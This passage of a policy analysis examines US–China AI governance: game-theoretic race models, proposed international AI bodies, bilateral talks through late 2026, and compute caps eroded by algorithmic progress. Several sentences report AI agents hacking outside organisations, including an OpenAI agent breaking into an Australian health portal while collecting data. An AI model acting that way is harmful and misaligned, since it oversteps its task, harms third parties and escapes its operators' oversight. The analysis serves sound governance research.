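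The neutral coalition might achieve more. In the previous section's stag hunt, a country that held back alone got 1, and each side had to be at least 50 per cent sure that the other would hold back. If the coalition's technology raised that payoff to 1.5, holding back would be worth 4p + 1.5(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rival holds back. Racing would still be worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so the required confidence would fall to one third. This would make a mutual slowdown easier to reach, provided that both countries believed the coalition would share its technology with them in a crisis.

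In the prisoner's dilemma the cushion does not have this effect. Even if it raised the payoff from holding back alone from 1 to 2.5, a country facing a restrained rival would get 4 by racing and 3 by holding back, so it would race. The rival would then do better to hold back, since it would get 2.5 instead of the 2 it would get by racing too. One country would end up ahead and the other would depend on the coalition's technology. The race might become less intense, but neither country would have accepted a limit in return for the other's. A Collaborative that trained its own frontier systems would also add a competitor, and in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, more teams usually mean more risk.

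One of the Collaborative's precedents did include restraint. The Baruch Plan, which American officials proposed in 1946, would have given an international Atomic Development Authority a monopoly over nuclear activities and required countries to give up dangerous work of their own. Governments never set up the Authority. Ho and colleagues cite it as an example of an international body that holds a powerful technology, but their Collaborative would exist alongside national programmes rather than replace them.

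### The AI Safety Project

The AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together to find ways to make AI reliable and hard to misuse. It would resemble CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would have its own engineers, large amounts of computing power, and access to advanced models through agreements with AI companies.

If the Project made precautions cheaper, competitors would have less reason to drop them. Faster safety research could also help competitors to slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of reversible pauses, firms no longer race unconditionally once the danger exceeds (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research. In their example, g is ½ and α is 2, so the boundary is 1 and a danger of 0.9 falls just below it. If the Project raised g to ¾, the boundary would fall to 0.5, and a danger of 0.9 would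 be well above it.

However, better safety research would probably also make racing less dangerous. In the example with the 10 per cent threshold, suppose the Project cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 8. That would be a large gain in itself. But each country would once again want to race even against a rival that held back, so the research might remove their common interest in slowing down.

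Even when the Project's work helped, the competitors would still have to coordinate by themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain a slowdown only if each sees its rival's progress soon enough to respond. The Project would publish methods, but its design includes no way for one government to learn how fast the other is going. The table therefore has "No" for safety research under geopolitical risk. Ho and colleagues also worried that the Project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful, and that companies might refuse access to their best models for fear that somebody would copy them.

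### The missing task

If all four bodies existed and worked well, the Commission would publish a respected assessment every few years, and the United States and China would pass the Governance Organization's audits. The Collaborative would bring good models to poor countries, and the Project would keep finding better safety methods. But the two countries could still train more capable systems as fast as they were able, without breaking any of the bodies' rules.

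The argument that the designs leave something out rests on three claims:

1. Rivals will restrain each other only if somebody brings them to a reciprocal limit, sets its level and adjusts it when circumstances change.
2. None of the eight functions consists of doing this.
3. None of the four institutions would do it as part of some other task.

The first claim is open to doubt, because states sometimes restrain each other without any institution. Maas and Villalobos note that some treaties create no organisation and work by establishing shared expectations and reciprocal behaviour, ideally until they enforce themselves. In the previous section's repeated game, restraint also held without an institution when the players were patient and a single breakout could not settle the contest. Two presidents could choose a limit at a summit, but keeping it up to date would be harder. Ho and colleagues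 cite estimates that the cost of the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. The fall comes partly from cheaper chips and partly from better methods, and better methods weaken any compute cap written in FLOP. So the claim holds if "somebody" can mean the two governments themselves, but it does not prove that they need a new organisation.

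The second claim depends on how broadly one reads "norms and standards". Ho and colleagues define this function as setting guidelines and standards for how AI can be developed, deployed and regulated. A rule against training any system above a certain size would fit that definition. If the Governance Organization adopted such a rule and each country obeyed it on condition that the other did, the result would be mutual restraint. This is the best objection to the claim that there is a gap, and it shows that widening one body's mandate could close it. But Ho and colleagues did not give the organisation that mandate. They wanted standards to make development safer and regulation more uniform, and in their table they rate standards as no help with geopolitical risk.

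On the third claim, the paper addresses part of mutual restraint. It says that agreements on geopolitical risk may become necessary, offers monitoring for them, and suggests rewards for countries that join and import restrictions against countries that do not. These proposals cover checking compliance, and partly cover how to punish a breach and make the terms attractive. The paper names nobody to bring the rivals together, choose the level of the limit, adjust it or decide when it should end.

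A list of AI institutions could include one that helps diplomats negotiate limits, since international bodies have helped to bring treaties about. Maas and Villalobos give the example of the United Nations Environment Programme, which helped governments reach the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. They also describe an earlier proposal by Kemp and others for a "Coordinator and Catalyser of International AI Law", which would promote new treaties on neglected issues.

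Ho and colleagues give two reasons that might explain the omission. First, they judge in a footnote that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be "highly difficult". This is a serious point, because each side would have little reason to keep a limit if it could not see whether the other was keeping it. But it counts equally against monitoring, which gets a "Yes" in the table, and in the same footnote they are more hopeful about the safety of advanced systems as a shared interest of the major powers. Second, they say in their conclusion that their list of functions is not exhaustive and that other groupings might be better. Even so, a government that adopted the four models as its plan would still have nobody to do the missing work.

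### The idea was already in print

On 22 May 2023, two months before the paper appeared, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, which called for some coordination among the leading development efforts. They suggested that major governments could set up a joint project that many of the existing efforts would become part of. Alternatively, everyone could agree that growth in AI capability at the frontier should be "limited to a certain rate per year", with a new organisation to back the agreement.

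This is a collective slowdown in the sense used here, but the authors gave it only a single clause. They did not say what the rate should be, how anybody would measure it or who would change it, and they did not mention China. "We" could mean the companies, their governments or both. They wrote much more about the organisation, "something like an IAEA" for efforts above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely companies could deploy their systems. They did not want to stop superintelligence altogether, which they thought would require something like a global surveillance regime that might fail anyway.

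Ho and colleagues cite the post among earlier proposals for a body like their Governance Organization, and the post's acknowledgements name one of them, Miles Brundage of OpenAI. The inspecting agency thus has a clear counterpart among the four models, but the yearly limit it might have enforced has none. Another co-author, Yoshua Bengio, had also written about the speed of AI development, in an April 2023 essay entitled *Slowing Down Development of AI Systems Passing the Turing Test*.

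### Certifying countries

A proposal from the following month offers a better means of enforcement. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which Ho also co-authored, suggested an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies.

Participating states would first agree on minimum standards for AI regulation. The organisation would then examine each country's laws and regulators, and certify the countries that met the standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The organisation might also make these bans a condition of certification, so a government that didn't enforce them would lose its own certificate. International punishment usually fails because each state hopes that others will take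 on the burden, but under this rule states could avoid punishing only by acting together.

Aviation works in a similar way. ICAO audits how countries oversee their airlines and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines if the country falls short of the standards, so any country that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets has to meet at least some of them.

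This regime could include a reciprocal limit. Trager and colleagues write that it may be crucial for institutions to "restrain competition among firms and states". In a footnote on licensing, they add that a strict cap on training compute could help manage the risk from unprecedentedly large models and, if well designed, would affect only the leading companies. If the minimum standards included such a cap, the United States and China would each lose trade by exceeding it, and a large enough loss could be the penalty needed to deter defection in a prisoner's dilemma.

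But Trager and colleagues leave the cap out of the international standards and mention it only as something national regulators might use. The standards have to wait until enough countries agree on them, so the regime would enforce a consensus without creating one. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack's summary of the report, suggests that even a partial consensus among a few major players would be enough to begin. For a limit on the frontier, those players would have to include the United States and China.

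Trade penalties would also be weaker against the United States and China than against almost any other country. Countries that imposed them would have to do without American or Chinese AI, and the United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it has partly used up that threat.

The regime's largest gap is that it leaves out AI that states build under their direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues had good reasons to start with civilian AI. Private companies were building most of the leading models, and in 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. They also thought that arms control is "often unsuccessful and tends to be difficult and slow", and hoped that experience with civilian rules would make it easier. But if a cap on civilian training began to limit developers, a government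 could move its most advanced work into a defence programme, where the cap would not apply, and each side would have to worry that the other had done so.

### Is the gap general?

The review by Maas and Villalobos covers 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorts them into seven models. The four bodies proposed by Ho and colleagues fit into this scheme. The models they don't cover are mostly forums for political consensus, emergency response, and institutions that enforce restrictions. People have therefore proposed limits on AI, and the review lists bans and moratoria among the mechanisms for enforcing restrictions.

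PauseAI, a campaign group, proposed an international agency that would have to approve every training run above a certain size. Andrea Miotti proposed a consortium that would run the world's only advanced AI laboratory, together with a global moratorium on systems above a compute threshold. In 2013, Wilson suggested a treaty on emerging technologies. If the treaty's expert panel found "reasonable grounds for concern", states would have to regulate the research or temporarily prohibit it. Wilson's panel would perform part of the missing task, because it would decide when a restriction should begin.

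These proposals would create rules that apply to everyone and an authority to enforce them. If the United States and China both accepted one, they would be restraining each other. But the proposals, at least as the review describes them, include little about why either country would accept, or what would happen if one stayed out. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman came closer to addressing the problem by suggesting a bilateral regime between Washington and Beijing, which might include "guardrails proposed and policed by a third party". That regime would involve the right two countries, but its guardrails may be safety rules that don't limit the pace of development.

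The claim that proposals leave out mutual restraint between the leading AI states therefore holds for the four models of Ho and colleagues, but not for all the literature of 2023, which included proposals for an international limit and for a US–China body. The review by Maas and Villalobos contains no worked-out proposal that combines the two, with a limit on each rival that depends on the other's and a procedure for changing it. They found most of the proposals vague about what the institution would need in order to work.

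Their review is also weak evidence about agreements that need no institution, because they deliberately left those out. They list the effects of reciprocity on treaty members' behaviour among the questions that scholars still had to study. Some later draft agreements, including the one by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, do contain detailed limits.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a "regime complex", in which several institutions handle different parts of AI governance. That would suit mutual restraint reasonably well, because the two governments could agree on a limit between themselves and use other bodies for science, standards or inspections. But dividing the work also makes it easier to miss a task, since each institution can assume that another is responsible for it.

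### Bodies that exist already

By 2026 governments had set up bodies that resembled all four models to some degree, but none had a mandate over the pace of frontier development. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts and Bengio as one of its two chairs, is close to the Commission. Its first report, in July, offered governments a shared evidence base, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A brief in September examined the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. The Panel's announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), warns that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities, but the Panel can only advise. Even its advice depends on a balance between scientific independence and political legitimacy, Tony Oweke argues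 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The international network of government AI safety institutes does some of the work of the Safety Project and some of the testing that a Governance Organization would need. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, in a study that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites, but testing a model does not give them power to slow the next one. China's main initiative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 states signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Magliveras, 2026). Its members include Russia and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). It resembles the Collaborative in its aims of joint research and more equal access,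 which Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) reports. Its main functions, as listed by the RCC, a telecommunications body of former Soviet states, are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI, which would tend to spread capable systems faster.

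## What US–China talks on AI have agreed so far

No existing body has a mandate over the pace of frontier AI development, but the American and Chinese governments could limit each other directly. They have held official talks on AI since 2024. By early December 2026 they had agreed to keep talking, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans in charge of some military decisions. None of these commitments limited what either country could build or how fast it could build it.

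| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | Did one side's promise depend on the other's? | Limit on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | To exchange views on AI risks | No | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To start a new official dialogue on AI | No | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | To continue the dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents | Not formally, though neither side is likely to keep sending alerts if it gets none | None |
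| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent | Not stated | None |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official talks on AI in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

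One reason was a mismatch between the delegations. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recount in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The two governments also had different aims. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like earlier dialogues on climate, while the United States saw them as a specialised channel for managing AI risks.

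The channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how it was staffed. Any limit meant to last for years would therefore need officials who stay in their posts when a president leaves.

Biden and Xi met again in November 2024, in Lima, and declared that people, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026 Asia Society still counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

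### Restraint that each side would have chosen anyway

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the Lima statement was not mutual restraint, even though both countries renounced the same thing on the same day. Each government had already decided, for its own reasons, to keep humans in control, and neither decision depended on the other. Their officials negotiated when and where to announce the policy.

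This is parallel restraint, in which two sides hold back at the same time but each would do so alone. Under reciprocal, or mutual, restraint, each side holds back only as long as the other does. The two differ in how a government would respond if it learned that its rival had stopped complying. If China let a computer decide when to launch nuclear missiles, the United States would still have good reason not to copy it, because a faulty American system could start a war by mistake. If China secretly resumed training during a joint pause, the United States would have good reason to resume as well.

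Parallel restraint is therefore much easier to agree on. Each side's best choice is to hold back whatever the other does, so nobody needs inspectors or penalties, and two presidents can agree to it in a sentence. But such an agreement is poor evidence that the same governments could keep a limit that required sacrifices, such as one on frontier training, where both would give up profits and perhaps military advantage.

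Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University gives the Lima statement more weight in a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. He thinks it drew a clear red line, and wants the two countries to persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt it and then to extend it to other strategic weapons. But he considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, partly because AI may bring benefits there. If automated systems gave one country much faster warning of an attack, the other would be tempted to automate too. Keeping humans in control would then depend on what the rival did, and a one-sentence statement might no longer be enough.

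### Beijing, May 2026

After Donald Trump returned to office, official talks on AI lapsed for more than a year. MacCarthy and Schonander trace their revival to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release it publicly. Five weeks later, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a new dialogue between their governments.

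Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", but China's foreign ministry confirmed only that there would be an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent was describing a form of non-proliferation, in which both countries would keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists but each could go on building whatever it liked.

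### Calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were using internally had hacked outside organisations. That month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that they urged the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request covered only AI systems that help build their successors, not AI development as a whole. The letter did not propose a speed, a way to measure it or a date when the limit would end.

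OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. Anthropic wanted the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that the way forward included coordinating to slow down future development as needed. Both companies had paused training after the hacking incidents but largely resumed it once they had strengthened their safeguards.

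Neither government took up the request. Around the beginning of September, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers read as China's conditions for the coming talks. In it, CCTV asked the Americans to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and to prove that any rules would bind American companies equally, for instance by investigating Anthropic and letting third parties audit it. The post also mentioned "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm. Although the post wasn't binding, this came closer to a reciprocal limit than anything the two governments have agreed since.

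The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States already meets most of the second condition. Export controls took Anthropic's most capable models off the market for weeks, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. But the think tank also describes the federal framework for approving new models as secret, and Chinese officials could hardly treat it as proof of American restraint if they can't read it.

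Bessent rejected the idea of a pause on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His remark is consistent with a stag hunt, in which the US races because it expects China to, and a credible Chinese offer to pause could change its mind. It is also consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, in which the US would race even if China paused. Trump's remarks later that month point towards the prisoner's dilemma. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

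### Washington, September 2026

Expectations for the first round of the new dialogue were low. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, expected the two sides to try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. According to one press report, the talks would not take place.

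The talks took place as part of a trade negotiation. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* describes the participants as economic officials, who discussed sharing information on risks and giving early warning of threats.

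MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended nearly the opposite in July. They wanted technical experts from the main government agencies to take part, and they wanted the talks kept separate from export controls so that neither side would trade safety promises for access to chips. Their advice seems right for an exchange of testing methods. But mutual restraint is a bargain, and trade officials are used to bargaining. If the two governments ever negotiated a limit, they would need both technical experts and trade officials.

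At the summit that followed, the presidents confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel and set the next round of talks for November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Separately, they planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw these steps as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That would remedy the main weakness of the Geneva channel, but the governments had still not agreed on any limit for the officials to oversee.

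When a reporter asked on 28 September whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that the United Nations should be the main channel. China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

It is unclear whether the incident channel is working yet. In an interview carried by CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) in early October, Kevin Rudd, global head of the Asia Society, said he understood it was already running. But on 10 November Bessent still spoke of a channel that the two sides had agreed to establish. It is also unclear what the threshold for an alert is, how soon a government would have to send one, and which officials would handle it.

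### Shenzhen, November 2026

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the separate dialogue session planned for November took place. AsiaOne's account of Bessent's interview after the trip does not mention it.

The week was awkward for cooperation. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to closed and exclusive groups when a reporter asked about a declaration on AI that the United States and nine other countries had signed (Yicai, 2026, *各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子*). Three days later Trump and Xi were warm in public but left the disputes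 over chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Bessent gave differing accounts of what the two sides had agreed on military AI. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first rule would cover an AI system that picks a single target, while the second might apply only to the launch of a whole operation. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Xi spoke more generally, calling on both countries to prevent AI risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026).

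A rule that a human must be involved may also achieve little unless that person checks what the AI has produced. CCTV News retold a CNN report that American forces had begun preparing to board a merchant ship because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. Humans were involved from the start, but the mistake was prevented by an officer who took a second look and found that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

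Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The agreement is therefore probably parallel restraint, like the Lima statement.

The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for what China calls a constructive relationship of strategic stability, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan could one day include limits on AI. Trump and Xi could next discuss such limits at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they expect to meet for the fourth time this year.

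### The case for starting small

Some experts think modest talks are the right approach for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI because its own security requires it, regardless of what the other does, and the two would share what they learned.

Sheehan first argues that even the leading scientists do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful, so getting better at building it safely matters more than having both countries follow the same rules. They could share methods of testing whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade human control. Such methods sometimes also help to build the dangerous ability, so officials would have to weigh each one. Sheehan thinks a technique that made models 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would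 probably be worth giving to an adversary. The Americans could also learn from China, which has spent four years building a system for registering and testing models.

He also argues that ignorance intensifies the race, because leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume it has none. Talks cannot prove that the other side is honest, but a government can soon learn from them whether the other side's officials have thought seriously about a risk. This helps it judge what those officials are likely to do.

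Unofficial talks offer some support for this view. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of a dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019 and have published three reports on terminology. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua writes in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that many experts on both sides had similar concerns, whatever their politics. The work on terminology is useful because two governments cannot limit frontier models until they agree on what a frontier model is. But the participants do not control any AI programme, and the dialogue has not produced any limits on AI in seven years.

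The main objection is that talks setting no limits do not change either side's incentives. A country that tests its models carefully gets much of the benefit itself, so it has a reason to test even if its rival does not. But a country that slows down bears all the losses from doing so, while both countries benefit from the lower risk of catastrophe. Parallel safety work by the two countries can therefore improve testing, but it cannot produce a slowdown that neither would choose alone.

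Sheehan partly accepts this. He writes that his approach may prove insufficient and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly, but he thinks binding agreements are probably impossible at present. MacCarthy and Schonander do not want the dialogue to aim even for shared norms. They write that red lines might come later, once gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. They quote a more ambitious proposal from Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter export controls, for agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities".

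The disagreement is partly about how much time there is. The first official session took place in May 2024 and the next, after the change of president, in September 2026. If meetings are 28 months apart, a gradual approach may not reach the question of limits before AI has automated much of its own development. It is also doubtful that parallel measures build the right kind of trust, because when a country does only what already suits it, its rival learns little about whether it would keep a promise that had become inconvenient.

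### What incident alerts could add

The incident channel may be the most useful step so far, because sending an alert puts the sender at a disadvantage. A government that reports a serious accident admits a failure and may reveal what its companies' models can do. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials value the talks partly for what they show about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials will have noticed the same thing. If both governments sent prompt and accurate alerts anyway, each would have some evidence that the other keeps its word even when doing so is to its disadvantage. They could sometimes check an alert against their own intelligence or later news reports.

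Alerts could also prevent an accident from ending a later agreement. Xiao warns that governments may find it hard to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting medical data broke into a portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. If it had broken into a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might well have taken the break-in for an American operation. If a pause had been in effect, they might also have concluded that the United States was secretly developing new cyberweapons, and resumed their own work.

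A third use is to define when restraint should begin. The Center for American Progress proposed that the two governments agree on which threats would require them to slow down. A narrow list of incidents serious enough to report could grow into a list of incidents after which both would pause certain kinds of training. The governments might find it easier to agree on such a rule in advance, when neither knows whose model will fail first. Shared evidence could also bring their estimates of the risk closer together. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted by the think tank, suggests that the United States could influence China by honestly showing what it has observed and how it is responding.

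All this depends on governments hearing about incidents in time. According to CCTV News, OpenAI noticed the Australian break-in only in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, almost three months after it happened. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have sped up that warning. Both countries would first have to require their companies to look for such incidents and report them quickly. The Center for American Progress adds that the two countries have a mixed record of using their existing hotlines.

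Alerts are about failures, so even with a perfect channel, a laboratory that secretly trained a far more capable model without an accident would have nothing to report. A partner in a slowdown most needs to know about this kind of training.

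## What an agreement would limit

The two governments have to agree on which training to forbid before either can look for it in the other's data centres. They could cap the compute used in a training run, or the chips and electrical power in data centres. They could also limit the capabilities that systems show in tests, the kinds of research developers do, or how fast AI improves.

A developer who stayed under a good limit would not build a catastrophic system, and each government could check from outside whether the other was complying. The limit would still work after researchers had found better algorithms, and it would not restrict ordinary users of AI. None of the five candidates meets all four conditions.

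| Limit on | Tracks the danger? | Visible from outside? | Survives better algorithms? | Spares ordinary use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly | Partly, because large runs need large data centres | No | Mostly |
| Chips or data-centre power | Loosely | Yes, for large sites | No | No |
| Tested capabilities | Closely, if the tests are good | No, testers need the model | Yes | Mostly |
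| Kinds of research | Indirectly | Barely | Yes, if researchers obey | Mostly |
| Pace of advance | Partly, since slow progress can still reach it | No, testers need the models | Yes, if tests measure the pace | Mostly |

What an agreement should limit also depends on which danger the two governments have in mind. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, put loss of control first, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, lost jobs and terrorists with bioweapons. Testing whether a model can help design a pathogen addresses only the last. A cap on the size of training runs might delay all five, but it would also stop some large models that pose none of these dangers.

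### A cap on training compute

The most detailed draft of a compute cap comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which they first circulated in November 2025. They would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do. They settled on compute because nobody can confidently predict the abilities of a new system before training it, whereas a developer can estimate the number of operations in advance. Their draft divides training runs into three bands:

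- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without reporting it.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must hand over its code, data and compute estimate beforehand, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

A separate cap limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. Many of these models took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and developers have published the weights of some of them. Governments could not stop people from running the published models, but could still limit how much people improve them.

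These limits only work together with a limit on chips. Under the draft, any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored data centre within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. They would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so an illegal training run on undeclared chips would be impractically slow. Governments would track new chips from the factory onwards and could cap yearly production to prevent stockpiling. Companies would keep their chips and could continue selling access to existing models.

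The cap is strict. Scher and colleagues set it slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the cap by then, and the leading developers have since gone much further beyond it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten models would be above 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap, by 2026. States have previously accepted limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

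### How fast a fixed cap slips

AI models become more capable per FLOP every few months, whereas battleships did not become stronger per ton that quickly. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every N months, then after t months a training run at the cap can produce a model that would have needed 2^(t/N) times as much compute at the start.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from October 2026, draws on an analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed to reach a given capability halved every 8.4 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(24/8.4), or about 7, in two years. A developer that obeyed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could then build a model that would have taken about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the agreement began. To hold capability steady, the two governments would have to cut the cap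 to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP by then.

The true rate is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for N of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used a different method and estimated a somewhat faster rate, with algorithms becoming about 3.5 times as efficient each year, counting improvements made after pretraining. However, it inferred the effect of extra compute from only two families of models.

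| Estimate | N (months) | Slip after one year | Slip after two years | Cap after two years, if it began at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow end of the interval | 14.3 | 1.8× | 3.2× | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Central estimate | 8.4 | 2.7× | 7.2× | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| 3.5 times a year | 6.6 | 3.5× | 12× | 8.2 × 10²² |
| Fast end of the interval | 4.5 | 6.3× | 40× | 2.5 × 10²² |

How often the governments must lower the cap depends on how much slippage they will tolerate. On the central estimate, they would have to halve it every 8.4 months to keep slippage below a factor of two. If they tolerated a factor of ten, they could wait 28 months. The first two official US–China sessions on AI were also 28 months apart. If the governments met only that often, the cap would become ten times looser between meetings.

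Algorithmic progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress in one step. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes even more to that change, finding that the switch from an older design accounted for 72 per cent of measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 compute levels. Two governments could lower their compute cap on a sensible schedule for years, and a single published advance could still leave it too high.

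The same study found that efficiency has improved less for small projects, because many improvements help only in large training runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of research may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field. At the 20-fold rate, a cap on runs that small would weaken by less than a factor of two in two years. Scher and colleagues would leave runs up to a million times larger unsupervised. A limit on those runs would probably weaken faster, but perhaps more slowly than a limit on frontier runs.

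All these rates come from research done mostly by people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that AI may take over algorithm research relatively early, because that research is intellectual work that feeds straight into the next training run. If AI doubled the central rate, the cap would loosen about 50-fold in two years instead of 7-fold.

A fixed compute cap also restricts more developers as spending grows. Epoch AI projected that the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP would rise from ten in 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. A cap at that level would therefore restrict a handful of companies at first and many later, while the most capable model it allowed would keep improving.

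### Banning the research that erodes the cap

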